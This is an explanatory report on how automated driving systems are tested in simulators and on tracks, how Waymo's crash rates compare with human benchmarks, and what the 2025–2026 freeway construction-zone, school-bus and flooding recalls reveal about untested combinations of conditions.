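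| System and track | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, virtual obstacles | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 8 failed | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, same track | 5 of 5 failed | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 failed | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator made the lidar system look safer than it was. It made the camera system look worse than it was on the familiar track and better in the unfamiliar room. Because the errors went in both directions, no single correction factor could fix them. Using a real car with simulated sensors barely helped, but adding virtual obstacles to real sensor data reproduced the real failure rate every time.

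The researchers then bypassed the lidar system's perception software and gave the system the exact positions of the obstacles. It completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones, so the failures came from perception. Liu and colleagues also bypassed perception in their tests of Autoware.

The simulated car's movements were inaccurate too. It travelled 30% too far at a given throttle setting, and its left turns were 45% too tight, although its right turns were nearly correct. The real car steered differently to each side, and the researchers suspect that the simulator's settings were based only on right turns.

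These numbers do not apply directly to a robotaxi, which has far better sensors and simulators than a robot car moving at walking pace or slower. The samples are also small. If the lidar system were equally reliable in simulation and reality, a split as uneven as four failures to none would occur about 8% of the time. The camera result on the familiar track is harder to attribute to chance, because a split of five to none would occur less than 1% of the time under the same assumption.

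### Fatal crashes replayed in Chandler, Arizona

A simulator can also recreate crashes that would be too dangerous to stage on a track. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) at Waymo simulated what would have happened if the company's ADS had replaced one of the drivers in fatal crashes in Chandler, where Waymo ran a driverless taxi service.

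Chandler had 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing who would use the results or why. The Waymo team excluded roads with speed limits above 45 mph and places its maps did not cover. It replaced only drivers of cars and other light vehicles, not motorcyclists or lorry drivers. That left 72 crashes and 91 drivers to replace, one at a time.

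Scanlon and colleagues used "initiator" for the road user whose unexpected action led to the crash and "responder" for the one who had to react. An ADS that replaced a speeding human responder and kept to the limit might have arrived too late to crash, so the researchers usually timed its approach to make the vehicles collide if neither reacted. The ADS started too far away to detect the other vehicle and drove normally, while the other vehicle took no evasive action. The researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

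| Role of the ADS | Simulations | No collision | Less severe collision | Similar collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

In the three similar collisions, another vehicle hit the ADS from behind. In the four less severe ones, another driver turned left across its path with little warning, and the ADS reduced the impact speed by 19% to 66%. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) states that the ADS "completely avoided or mitigated" every crash except those in which another vehicle hit it from behind. That is accurate, but one of the mitigated crashes still happened at 35 mph, with a 37% risk of serious injury.

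The 100% figure is less informative than the 82% figure. Twelve of the initiators at junctions had run red lights, and six drivers had drifted off the road without hitting another vehicle. An ADS avoids such crashes if it stops at red lights and stays in its lane, as most human drivers usually do. In the 32 collisions behind the 82% figure, the ADS had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 20 of them without braking or steering hard.

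Testing an ADS on human crashes cannot reveal the new kinds of crash it might cause. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this and do not present their results as a complete estimate of the ADS's safety. A test set of red-light runners and drifting drivers contains no cases where a human passed a pedestrian safely but the ADS failed to recognise the pedestrian.

The simulation may also have been too easy. Waymo had checked its sensor model against recorded data, but the model reproduced average performance, and a real crash may happen when a sensor is performing unusually badly. The reconstructions left out most of the surrounding traffic, which could have blocked the vehicle's view. Every crash took place on a dry road. Some collisions were avoided so narrowly that a slight change in timing could have caused them, although a few of the mitigated ones might also have become near misses.

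### Simulators that learn from recordings

Engineers traditionally build a simulated street by hand or from laser scans and write equations for its light and physics. Neural networks can instead learn from recorded driving to generate simulated sensor data. In the 2026 review, 41 of the 179 studies that tried to reduce the reality gap used generated or altered content of this kind. A "world model" also predicts how a scene will change as the car and other road users act, so driving software can drive through the generated scene.

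Developers such as Nuro already use generated scenes to fill gaps in their recordings. Liu and colleagues suggest Nvidia's Cosmos world models as one way to extend their tests to end-to-end systems. Testing these systems requires realistic sensor data because engineers cannot bypass their perception. Liu and colleagues also hope that world models will imitate human drivers more faithfully over long periods, but say that simulated drivers still differ from human ones.

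Generated images can look convincing and still be poor tests of driving software. Researchers often score them by how closely their statistical features match those of real images. A good score does not show that the software would detect the same pedestrians in both, so engineers have to test that separately.

Using one learned model to test another can also be circular. If the simulator and the driving software learned from the same recordings, they may have the same gaps. Suppose the software misses one in 1,000 pedestrians on real roads, mostly people in unusual clothing who hardly appear in the recordings. In 80% of these cases, the simulator, which had the same few examples to learn from, draws a more ordinary pedestrian, whom the software detects. The simulated tests then show one miss in 5,000, and running more of them would not bring that figure closer to the real rate.

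Engineers can partly avoid this circularity by using recordings that neither model was trained on. They recreate a recorded scene in the simulator and check whether the software makes the same mistakes in the recording and the simulation. This works only for situations someone has recorded. Engineers may have to stage a rare hazard on a track, such as a parked pickup with a ladder, and compare the real sensor data with what the simulator generates.

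### Deciding where to run each test

A large set of scenarios may need a simulator for some tests and a track for others. *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (2021) proposed assigning each test to a set-up that would give results valid enough for the test's purpose. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD*, turned this idea into a check that a computer can run.

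They extended their machine-readable ODD with four ratings, each low, medium or high: how well the set-up protects people, how complex a test it can handle, how closely it reproduces the surroundings, and how closely the tested system matches the production version. Engineers state the levels each test needs and each set-up offers. A program then compares the two, along with ODD conditions such as the position of the sun.

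| Typical set-up | Protection from harm | Realism of the surroundings | Match to the production system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | High | Usually lower | Usually lower |
| Real hardware with simulated inputs | High | Usually low | High |
| Track | Low | High | High |

Skoglund and colleagues use the example of a lorry that reverses into a loading bay by itself while a fixed camera checks that nobody is behind it. The system works only in daylight, and low sun can dazzle the camera. The CARLA simulator lets engineers set the sun's position but does not reproduce the glare reliably. They gave CARLA a low rating when the sun was no more than 10 degrees above the horizon and within 10 degrees of a particular direction, and a medium rating otherwise. For a test with the sun in that low position, their program rejected CARLA and accepted a hardware rig with a scale-model lorry.

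The check depends on engineers already knowing where a simulator is unreliable. If nobody had noticed the problem with glare, the program would have sent those tests to CARLA, and the camera might have passed them. The three-level ratings are also coarse, and Skoglund and colleagues describe them as preliminary. For numerical requirements, the program checks only that the requirement does not exceed what the set-up offers. That does not work for conditions such as temperature, where a set-up can also have a lower limit.

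Engineers can look for unknown weaknesses in a simulator by also running track tests of scenarios it seems able to handle. The hesitating-pedestrian team did this by choosing clearly safe and marginal cases as well as unsafe ones, and the near miss at 1.94 metres came from a marginal case. If the team had tested only the simulated failures on the track, it would have found the false alarms but missed the case in which the simulator predicted too safe an outcome.

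Public roads have the most realistic conditions, but engineers cannot schedule a downpour or safely ask a child to run in front of the car. Road tests are therefore more useful for checking whether the simulator's ordinary traffic and sensor data are realistic, and for finding situations to add to the simulated and track tests.

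## What the crash records of deployed fleets show

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle. About 92 million of these were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo publishes crash rates for these miles and updates them every few months. The June figures were the newest available in late November.

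The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published figures imply these approximate counts:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
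| Pedestrian crash with injury | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist crash with injury | 8 | 43 | 82% |

The 95% figure is based on only three crashes. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

The count of three may also rise without any new crashes. Waymo's figures for the end of 2025 implied three serious-injury crashes, and the number did not change over the next 100 million miles, in which human drivers would have had about 20 more. This may be partly because Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report records a death or an incapacitating injury, and lists it as "unknown" until it has the report. In June 2026, for example, a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to the company's report in The Machine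 Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

### How Waymo builds the comparison

Since 2021, the US road safety regulator NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving their automated vehicles, under a rule called the Standing General Order. The reports include many minor collisions that a human driver would not report to the police. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore bases its main comparison with human drivers on crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, which are easier to identify in both sets of records.

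Waymo calculates a crash rate for human drivers from state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. The rate per car is the fair comparison for a Waymo, which mostly collides with cars outside its own fleet. In 2022, American roads had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles driven.

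Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach police records, and Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for this. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably favours the human drivers.

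The last step accounts for where in each city the cars drive. Waymo (2025) added this adjustment in March 2025, because human crash rates are higher in the dense districts where a taxi spends much of its time. If wⱼ is the share of Waymo's miles in area j, and hⱼ is the human crash rate there, the benchmark is

B = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Suppose human drivers crash 6 times per million miles downtown and twice per million in the suburbs. If 20% of their driving is downtown, their average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with a human benchmark of 4.8. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day in the same way because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

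### Checks by other researchers

Waymo's researchers have published earlier versions of this comparison in peer-reviewed journals. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million rider-only miles with human benchmarks for 11 types of crash. In Jang's summary of their main result (*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, 2026), the reduction was largest for collisions between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle injury crashes were also significantly reduced. The same pattern appears at 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, against 72 expected. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against 169 expected.

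The most thorough outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 federal records from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and events that were not really crashes, which left 736. They then asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved driverless Waymos.

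Excluding freeways, Waymo's vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles over 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but it was based on only two crashes.

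The IIHS researchers did their own analysis, but they still relied on Waymo for the mileage and for the written accounts of its crashes. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo staff on a checklist for studies of this kind. Their paper is most useful as a test of the human benchmark, because they built theirs differently:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars, to June 2026 | Waymo's human benchmark | IIHS human rate, 2021–2024 |
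|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 |
| All locations | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1.49 |

The two human rates for San Francisco differ by a factor of five. Teoh and colleagues made no correction for unreported crashes and used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo uses county records and gives most weight to the districts where its cars drive. This choice affects the headline result because San Francisco supplies more than half of the injury crashes Waymo expects of human drivers.

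Comparing Waymo's current rate with the IIHS benchmark is unfair to the company. The comparison counts every alleged injury in a Waymo crash but only the injuries that human drivers reported, and Waymo drives on busy city streets while the benchmark covers a much wider area. Waymo's injury crash rate is still 55% lower. The size of the reduction is uncertain, but the benchmark would have to be far too high to account for all of it.

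Jang's study avoids the problem of mileage because it compares only the types of crash that occur, so it can include every company that reports to NHTSA. Jang used a language model to sort the written accounts by crash type, then compared up to 576 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was between a fifth and just over half as large. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car was hit from behind about eight times as often as it hit the vehicle ahead. For human drivers, the two are equally common.

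These results cannot show whether automated cars crash more or less often. The model also classified only 74% of crash types correctly, and the result for turning crashes did not hold in every check that avoided the model's labels. Jang's most useful warning is about the written accounts, which the companies supply. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model identified this from the text in only 7. Jang therefore used the contact records for the rear-end result.

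The same caution applies to reviews that rely on the companies' descriptions. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 Waymo crashes with an injury or airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 more, someone hit it from a different direction. The review concluded that Waymo could not have prevented most of the 78.

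### Deaths and the RAND threshold

At least three fatal crashes have involved driverless Waymos. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 98 mph hit several vehicles, including an empty Waymo, at a red light in San Francisco, according to Hastings and Hastings' *Waymo (AV) accident statistics*. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a car park. The rider fell into the path of another car and later died.

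The third crash happened in Dallas in August 2026, after the period Waymo's published figures cover. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that an SUV struck a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of a Waymo, which had slowed to 5 mph. He hit the side of the Waymo and later died in hospital. Police said nobody was at fault.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock, writing for RAND, calculated would be enough if nobody died. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars cover more than 4 million miles a week, so the company must have passed 275 million in early July. The requirement rises to 578 million miles with two deaths and about 710 million with three.

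Those distances are too long for this comparison. RAND divided all road deaths by all vehicle miles, so a collision between two cars that killed one person counted as one death over both cars' miles. Counting every fatal crash that a Waymo is involved in calls for the equivalent human figure. Teoh and colleagues' data contain 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026, and they had been in at least two. A fleet with the human rate would have a chance of

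e⁻⁶ × (1 + 6 + 18) = 6%

of being in two or fewer. That is encouraging but just misses the usual 5% standard, and the calculation makes no adjustment for the districts where Waymo drives. The company itself says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not publish a separate fatal crash rate. With three fatal crashes, a fleet would need about 350 million miles to meet the standard on this benchmark. At its recent pace of 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach that around the end of 2026 if there were no more deaths.

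By Waymo's definitions, both of the 2025 deaths should be among its three serious-injury crashes. If they are, the company has had far fewer serious injuries than human drivers would have had, but its reduction in fatal crashes so far is closer to two-thirds than to 95%. With such small numbers, one more or one fewer death would change that estimate substantially.

### What the figures leave out

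Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. The company says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate freeway comparison. Freeways accounted for 22% of the human crash involvements in the IIHS data. Even on other roads, the Waymo crashes come from slower driving. Nearly half of the 64 were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, and none were on roads with limits above 45 mph. Waymo's five areas also get little snow, so its crash rate and the human benchmark provide little information about winter driving. Quartz reports similar objections from analysts, who note that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads and that severe crashes are still few.

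The comparison also omits crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways took a wrong turn onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA but excludes such cases from the comparison because police records of human crashes also leave out vehicles that nobody hit. The rule treats Waymos and human drivers alike, but it favours a car whose typical mistake, according to Understanding AI, is stopping in the wrong place. The effect is probably small, since only two of the 78 crashes in that review involved no contact with the Waymo.

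Another objection is that a car with nobody inside has fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample, 31 were empty. In Jang's data, 44% of crashes involving an occupied automated car injured someone, compared with 14% of those involving an empty one and 28% overall. If all of Waymo's crashes had caused injuries at the rate for occupied cars, the company would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, and the reduction would be 72% instead of 82%. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes are also down by 82%. This is a good answer because the airbag comparison also needs no correction for unreported injuries.

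Some critics think average human driving is the wrong standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) reported the IIHS result but called the human standard far too low, and Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not make a vehicle "safe", since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared its vehicles with newer human-driven cars, from model years 2018 to 2021. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims, though the bodily-injury result is based on only two claims.

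Waymo also pools crash data from all its software versions since 2020. More than 80% of the miles date from 2025 or later, so old software does not dominate the total. The greater danger is that the total could hide a fault in a new version. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes over 10 million miles, the pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles. Waymo points out that researchers also pool different versions of technologies such as automatic emergency braking, and says it evaluates each release separately before using it. Outsiders cannot check individual versions because the public records give only broad version labels and Waymo does not publish the mileage of each update.

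Outsiders know even less about other fleets, so the evidence of a low crash rate applies only to Waymo. Zoox, Tesla and other American companies do not publish comparable driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Tesla also redacts the accounts of its crashes. In China, Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had driven over 118 million driverless miles, but the government releases no crash data.

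### Using the evidence in a wider domain

Widening the ODD changes the mix of driving behind a fleet's overall crash rate and adds situations for which there may be no data. Suppose Waymo kept its rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles on familiar streets but did 10% of its driving in snow. Its average would stay below the present human benchmark of 3.77 until its rate in snow reached about 32, or 47 times its usual rate, so a good average would be weak evidence that it could drive safely in snow.

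Results from new cities are somewhat encouraging. In Atlanta, Waymo has had about 7 injury crashes, compared with the 56 it would expect from human drivers. Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, told Waymo that its consistent results across cities strengthen the conclusions. But Atlanta is another large southern city with little snow, and Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply where Waymo has not yet operated.

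Insurers have to put a number on this uncertainty, since they must set a price before a fleet has any record in a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, starts from a standard insurance formula that blends a city's own crash rate with the average for all cities:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate, where Z = E / (E + K)

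E is the number of miles driven in the city. K is larger when crash rates fluctuate more within each city and smaller when the cities really differ from one another. Jang applied the formula to 648 Waymo crashes, including minor ones, from June 2025 to April 2026, and an estimated 116 million miles of driving. The resulting weights imply that K is about 56 million miles, so a city needs that much driving before its own record counts for half of the estimate.

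Phoenix had 2.9 crashes per million miles over 47 million miles, compared with an average of 5.6. Its own record gets a weight of 0.46 and the average gets the rest, which raises its estimate to 4.4. Austin had 10.2 crashes per million miles over only 7 million miles, so its record gets a weight of 0.12 and its estimate falls to 6.1.

A new city has no record, so E and Z are both zero and the basic formula simply gives it the average. Jang's method instead borrows more from cities that resemble it. A neural network compares places by their road layout, population, land use and human crash history, and gives each pair of cities a similarity S between 0 and 1. If there were only one existing city to borrow from, the new city's predicted difference from the average, on a logarithmic scale, would be S times the existing city's. The share of the uncertainty about that difference, measured as variance,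 that would remain is

1 − S²

Boston and San Francisco have a similarity of 0.87, so San Francisco's record would remove about three-quarters of the uncertainty about Boston. At a similarity of 0.5, it would remove only a quarter.

The paper's predictions for actual cities need correcting because its formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version. The predicted median for Boston is 1.2 crashes per million miles, far below the 2.9 to 10.2 that Waymo had in its existing cities. Including the effect of the main software version would multiply Boston's figure by about six, to around 7, which is close to San Francisco's rate.

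Jang also tested the method by hiding each of the four existing cities in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. Models that allowed cities to differ did much better than one that gave them all the same crash rate. Using the learned similarities did not clearly improve the predictions further, and Jang estimates that detecting such an improvement reliably would take about twelve cities.

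The similarity score can reflect only the features included in the model. Jang's model includes rain and fog but not snow. It rates Denver as similar to Austin and Phoenix, and gives Denver the narrowest range of the three new cities. Miami gets the widest range, although only Boston and Denver get regular snow.

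## What incidents reveal about conditions that testing missed

Incident reports help find conditions that a fleet's cars mishandle, even when its crash rate is low. A single report of a car driving into a closed lane proves that the fleet's software can make that mistake, however many safe trips the fleet has completed.

Incident reports cannot show how often a mistake happens because they don't count the times the cars handled the same situation correctly. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from recall documents that Waymo had eleven closed-lane incidents on freeways between 1 October and 9 November 2026. The failure rate would be one in 100 if its cars passed 1,100 closures in that time, but one in 10,000 if they passed 110,000.

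Incident counts are often incomplete. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but when a car enters a work zone and hits nothing, the agency may learn of it only because somebody filmed it. When NHTSA began investigating Waymo in May 2024, it had the company's collision reports but learned of other incidents, including cars entering construction zones, from public sources. In 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation after a Waymo passed a stopped school bus. Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

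### Waymo's year on the freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and the same thing happened five times on 19 April. Highway authorities had planned these closures. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures.

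On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger who said the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. Waymo stopped its freeway rides and in June recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. It began installing new software on 16 June and resumed some freeway driving on 25 June. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported that public rides started to return on 29 July.

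On 5 November, three Waymos entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). The next day, another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Rivers adds that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Three more incidents involving closed lanes followed on 9 November.

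California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways starting 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". He said the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, despite the corrective action Waymo took after May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

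Waymo then paused freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the five areas that had them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company said the US 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with California officials to resume service.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes and the other junctions where police direct traffic by hand. Waymo had already fixed the hand-signal fault, but at the end of November it was still working on the closed-lane one. Its cars were still off the freeways on 30 November, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026). Waymo continues to test there with specialists at the wheel, according to Nusca's *What California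 regulators want from Waymo* (2026).

The DMV and Waymo could both be right, because eleven entries without a collision are weak evidence that the entries were safe. If each had a 20% chance of ending in a collision, Waymo would still have had a 9% chance of avoiding a collision in all eleven. At 95% confidence, the record rules out only a collision risk above 24% per entry. The incidents also don't appear in Waymo's published crash rates, which exclude freeways.

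### Why roadworks move the edge of the ODD

Waymo's ODD included freeways, where any fleet will eventually encounter roadworks. Driving within the ODD therefore included staying out of closed lanes, and the car should not have entered one.

Roadwork is harder to anticipate than most limits of an ODD. The edge of a mapped area is fixed and the time of dusk is known in advance, but a road crew can close a lane in the evening, extend the closure along the road during the night and remove it by morning. A car might use a lane safely at 9 p.m. and find it closed an hour later, even though the ODD definition hasn't changed.

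A company can add planned closures to its maps, but a crew may start early or put the cones in a different place, and emergency closures aren't scheduled. The car also has to recognise a closure's boundary from signs, cones and the behaviour of other drivers. When police hold back traffic, there may be no cones, only a few patrol cars moving along with the traffic behind them.

Cones are particularly difficult for software that relies on keeping clear of solid objects, because a row of cones does not physically block the road. If the cones are 50 feet apart, each gap is about three times as long as the car, and the lane behind them may be the emptiest on the road. The software has to treat the whole row, including the gaps, as a barrier.

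Planetizen reports that experts are puzzled that freeways, supposedly the easiest roads for automated vehicles, now seem to be the hardest. This may be partly because most freeway miles are easy, but the difficult moments leave little room for error. With a half-second response and the braking rate from the earlier following-distance example, a car needs about 16 metres to stop from 25 mph and 86 metres from 65 mph. Stopping in a freeway lane is also dangerous, so a car cannot brake hard whenever its software is uncertain.

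### Why the repairs did not last

Waymo attributed the May incidents to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The June update improved recognition of construction zones, raised their priority, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be inside one. Waymo separately improved its handling of planned closures and gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a zone.

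Some of these measures work only after the car has recognised the construction zone, so they would not slow a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one. NHTSA's report also describes a better response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. That improvement would not have applied on I-280 if there were no roadworks where the police held back traffic.

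The US 101 entries are harder to explain because they involved the kind of closure the update covered. Waymo has attributed the closed-lane fault to "unusual circumstances", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The article also says the three cars entered on separate occasions, which makes it less likely that two of them followed the first.

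The June repair was also Waymo's second attempt. After the Phoenix incidents, in which cars missed signs at ramps, the company improved how its cars handled closures. A month later, cars in the Bay Area drove between cones. This resembles Koopman's pesticide paradox, since the first repair left a related fault in place. The November recall covers "closed freeway lanes", a broader term than June's "construction zones", so Waymo may have decided its earlier description was too narrow.

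### A test that could have exposed the fault

Construction zones were a known hazard by 2024, and any reasonable list of freeway scenarios would include them. A developer could have tested several, recorded the category as covered and still missed the fault.

The second cause Waymo gave suggests a more useful test, which combines a closure with another hazard. For example, a lorry could drift towards the car from the open lane just as the car passes a gap in the cones. Software with the wrong priorities might pass with either the cones or the lorry alone, but fail when both are present. Pairwise testing would include this combination if someone had listed competing hazards as an attribute. Testers would also need to vary the cone spacing, sign positions, light and speed.

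None of the eleven autumn incidents involved a collision, so a test that checked only for collisions, like the behavioural tests of Autoware, would have passed the car in all of them. The test should instead fail the car as soon as it crosses the line of cones.

As with unfamiliar hazards, testers need 299 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the car enters fewer than 1% of closures of a given kind. At 25 runs a day, the pace of the hesitating-pedestrian experiment, testing each kind of closure would take 12 days on a track.

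Simulation is faster, but a simulator that bypasses the perception software could reveal only that the car has the wrong priorities, not that it fails to recognise the cones. Drives with a specialist at the wheel involve real cones and traffic, but the specialist will usually take over before the car enters the closed lane.

Engineers could also replay the recordings from the 13 entries in April and May. New software that failed on them would not be ready, but software that passed might still fail at a closure with a different layout.

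### Stopped school buses

A software update caused the school-bus fault. In most American states, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and wait until it finishes loading or unloading. In autumn 2025, some Waymos stopped or began to stop correctly, then drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a conflict between two rules. Waymo's software is designed to yield to a stopped school bus, but also to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. Both rules already existed when a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. After the change, the software sometimes classified the waiting Waymo as an obstruction, and the car moved off to get out of the way.

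The condition was inside the ODD, since school buses stop on ordinary city streets in daylight. Waymo's fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025, but the fault first appeared in the August release, so those miles could not have revealed it. This illustrates Koopman's warning that an update can invalidate earlier experience.

Waymo's engineers noticed that the cars were passing more school buses, found the cause in October and began to install a correction on 5 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It said the systems for detecting and avoiding people still worked while the cars passed the buses. That reduces the danger, but a child who steps out from in front of a bus may leave the car little time to react.

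A scenario test that ended as soon as the car stopped could easily have missed the fault. The test needs to continue until the bus folds its stop arm, and developers need to repeat it for every release. In Sun and colleagues' simulated Autoware crash, the danger came after a successful stop, which is another reason to run tests longer.

The hand-signal recall of November 2026 concerns a similar mistake, in which cars did not stay stopped when a police officer told them to. The junctions were also on ordinary streets, but an officer's instructions can override the traffic lights, so the car has to give the officer priority until the officer waves it on.

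### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this behavior on higher-speed roads as the defect. Testing therefore missed the combination of deep water and a fast road. Better perception alone would not have helped, because the car had already detected the water.

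Waymo's response suggests that this combination was inside its ODD. On the same day, the company changed the "approved scope of operation" to exclude more conditions in which a car was likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. It used weather restrictions and map changes while it worked on a permanent remedy.

Narrowing the ODD was quick and probably prevented some repeats, but it did not correct the car's response to deep water. A burst water main can flood a road on a clear day, when no weather restriction applies, and the car would still need to stop.

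### Familiar conditions in unfamiliar combinations

In most of these failures, the cars met cones, buses, police officers or water, all of which a developer could have listed in advance. The difficulty came from how two conditions or two driving rules interacted, so a list of individual objects would have given developers little warning.

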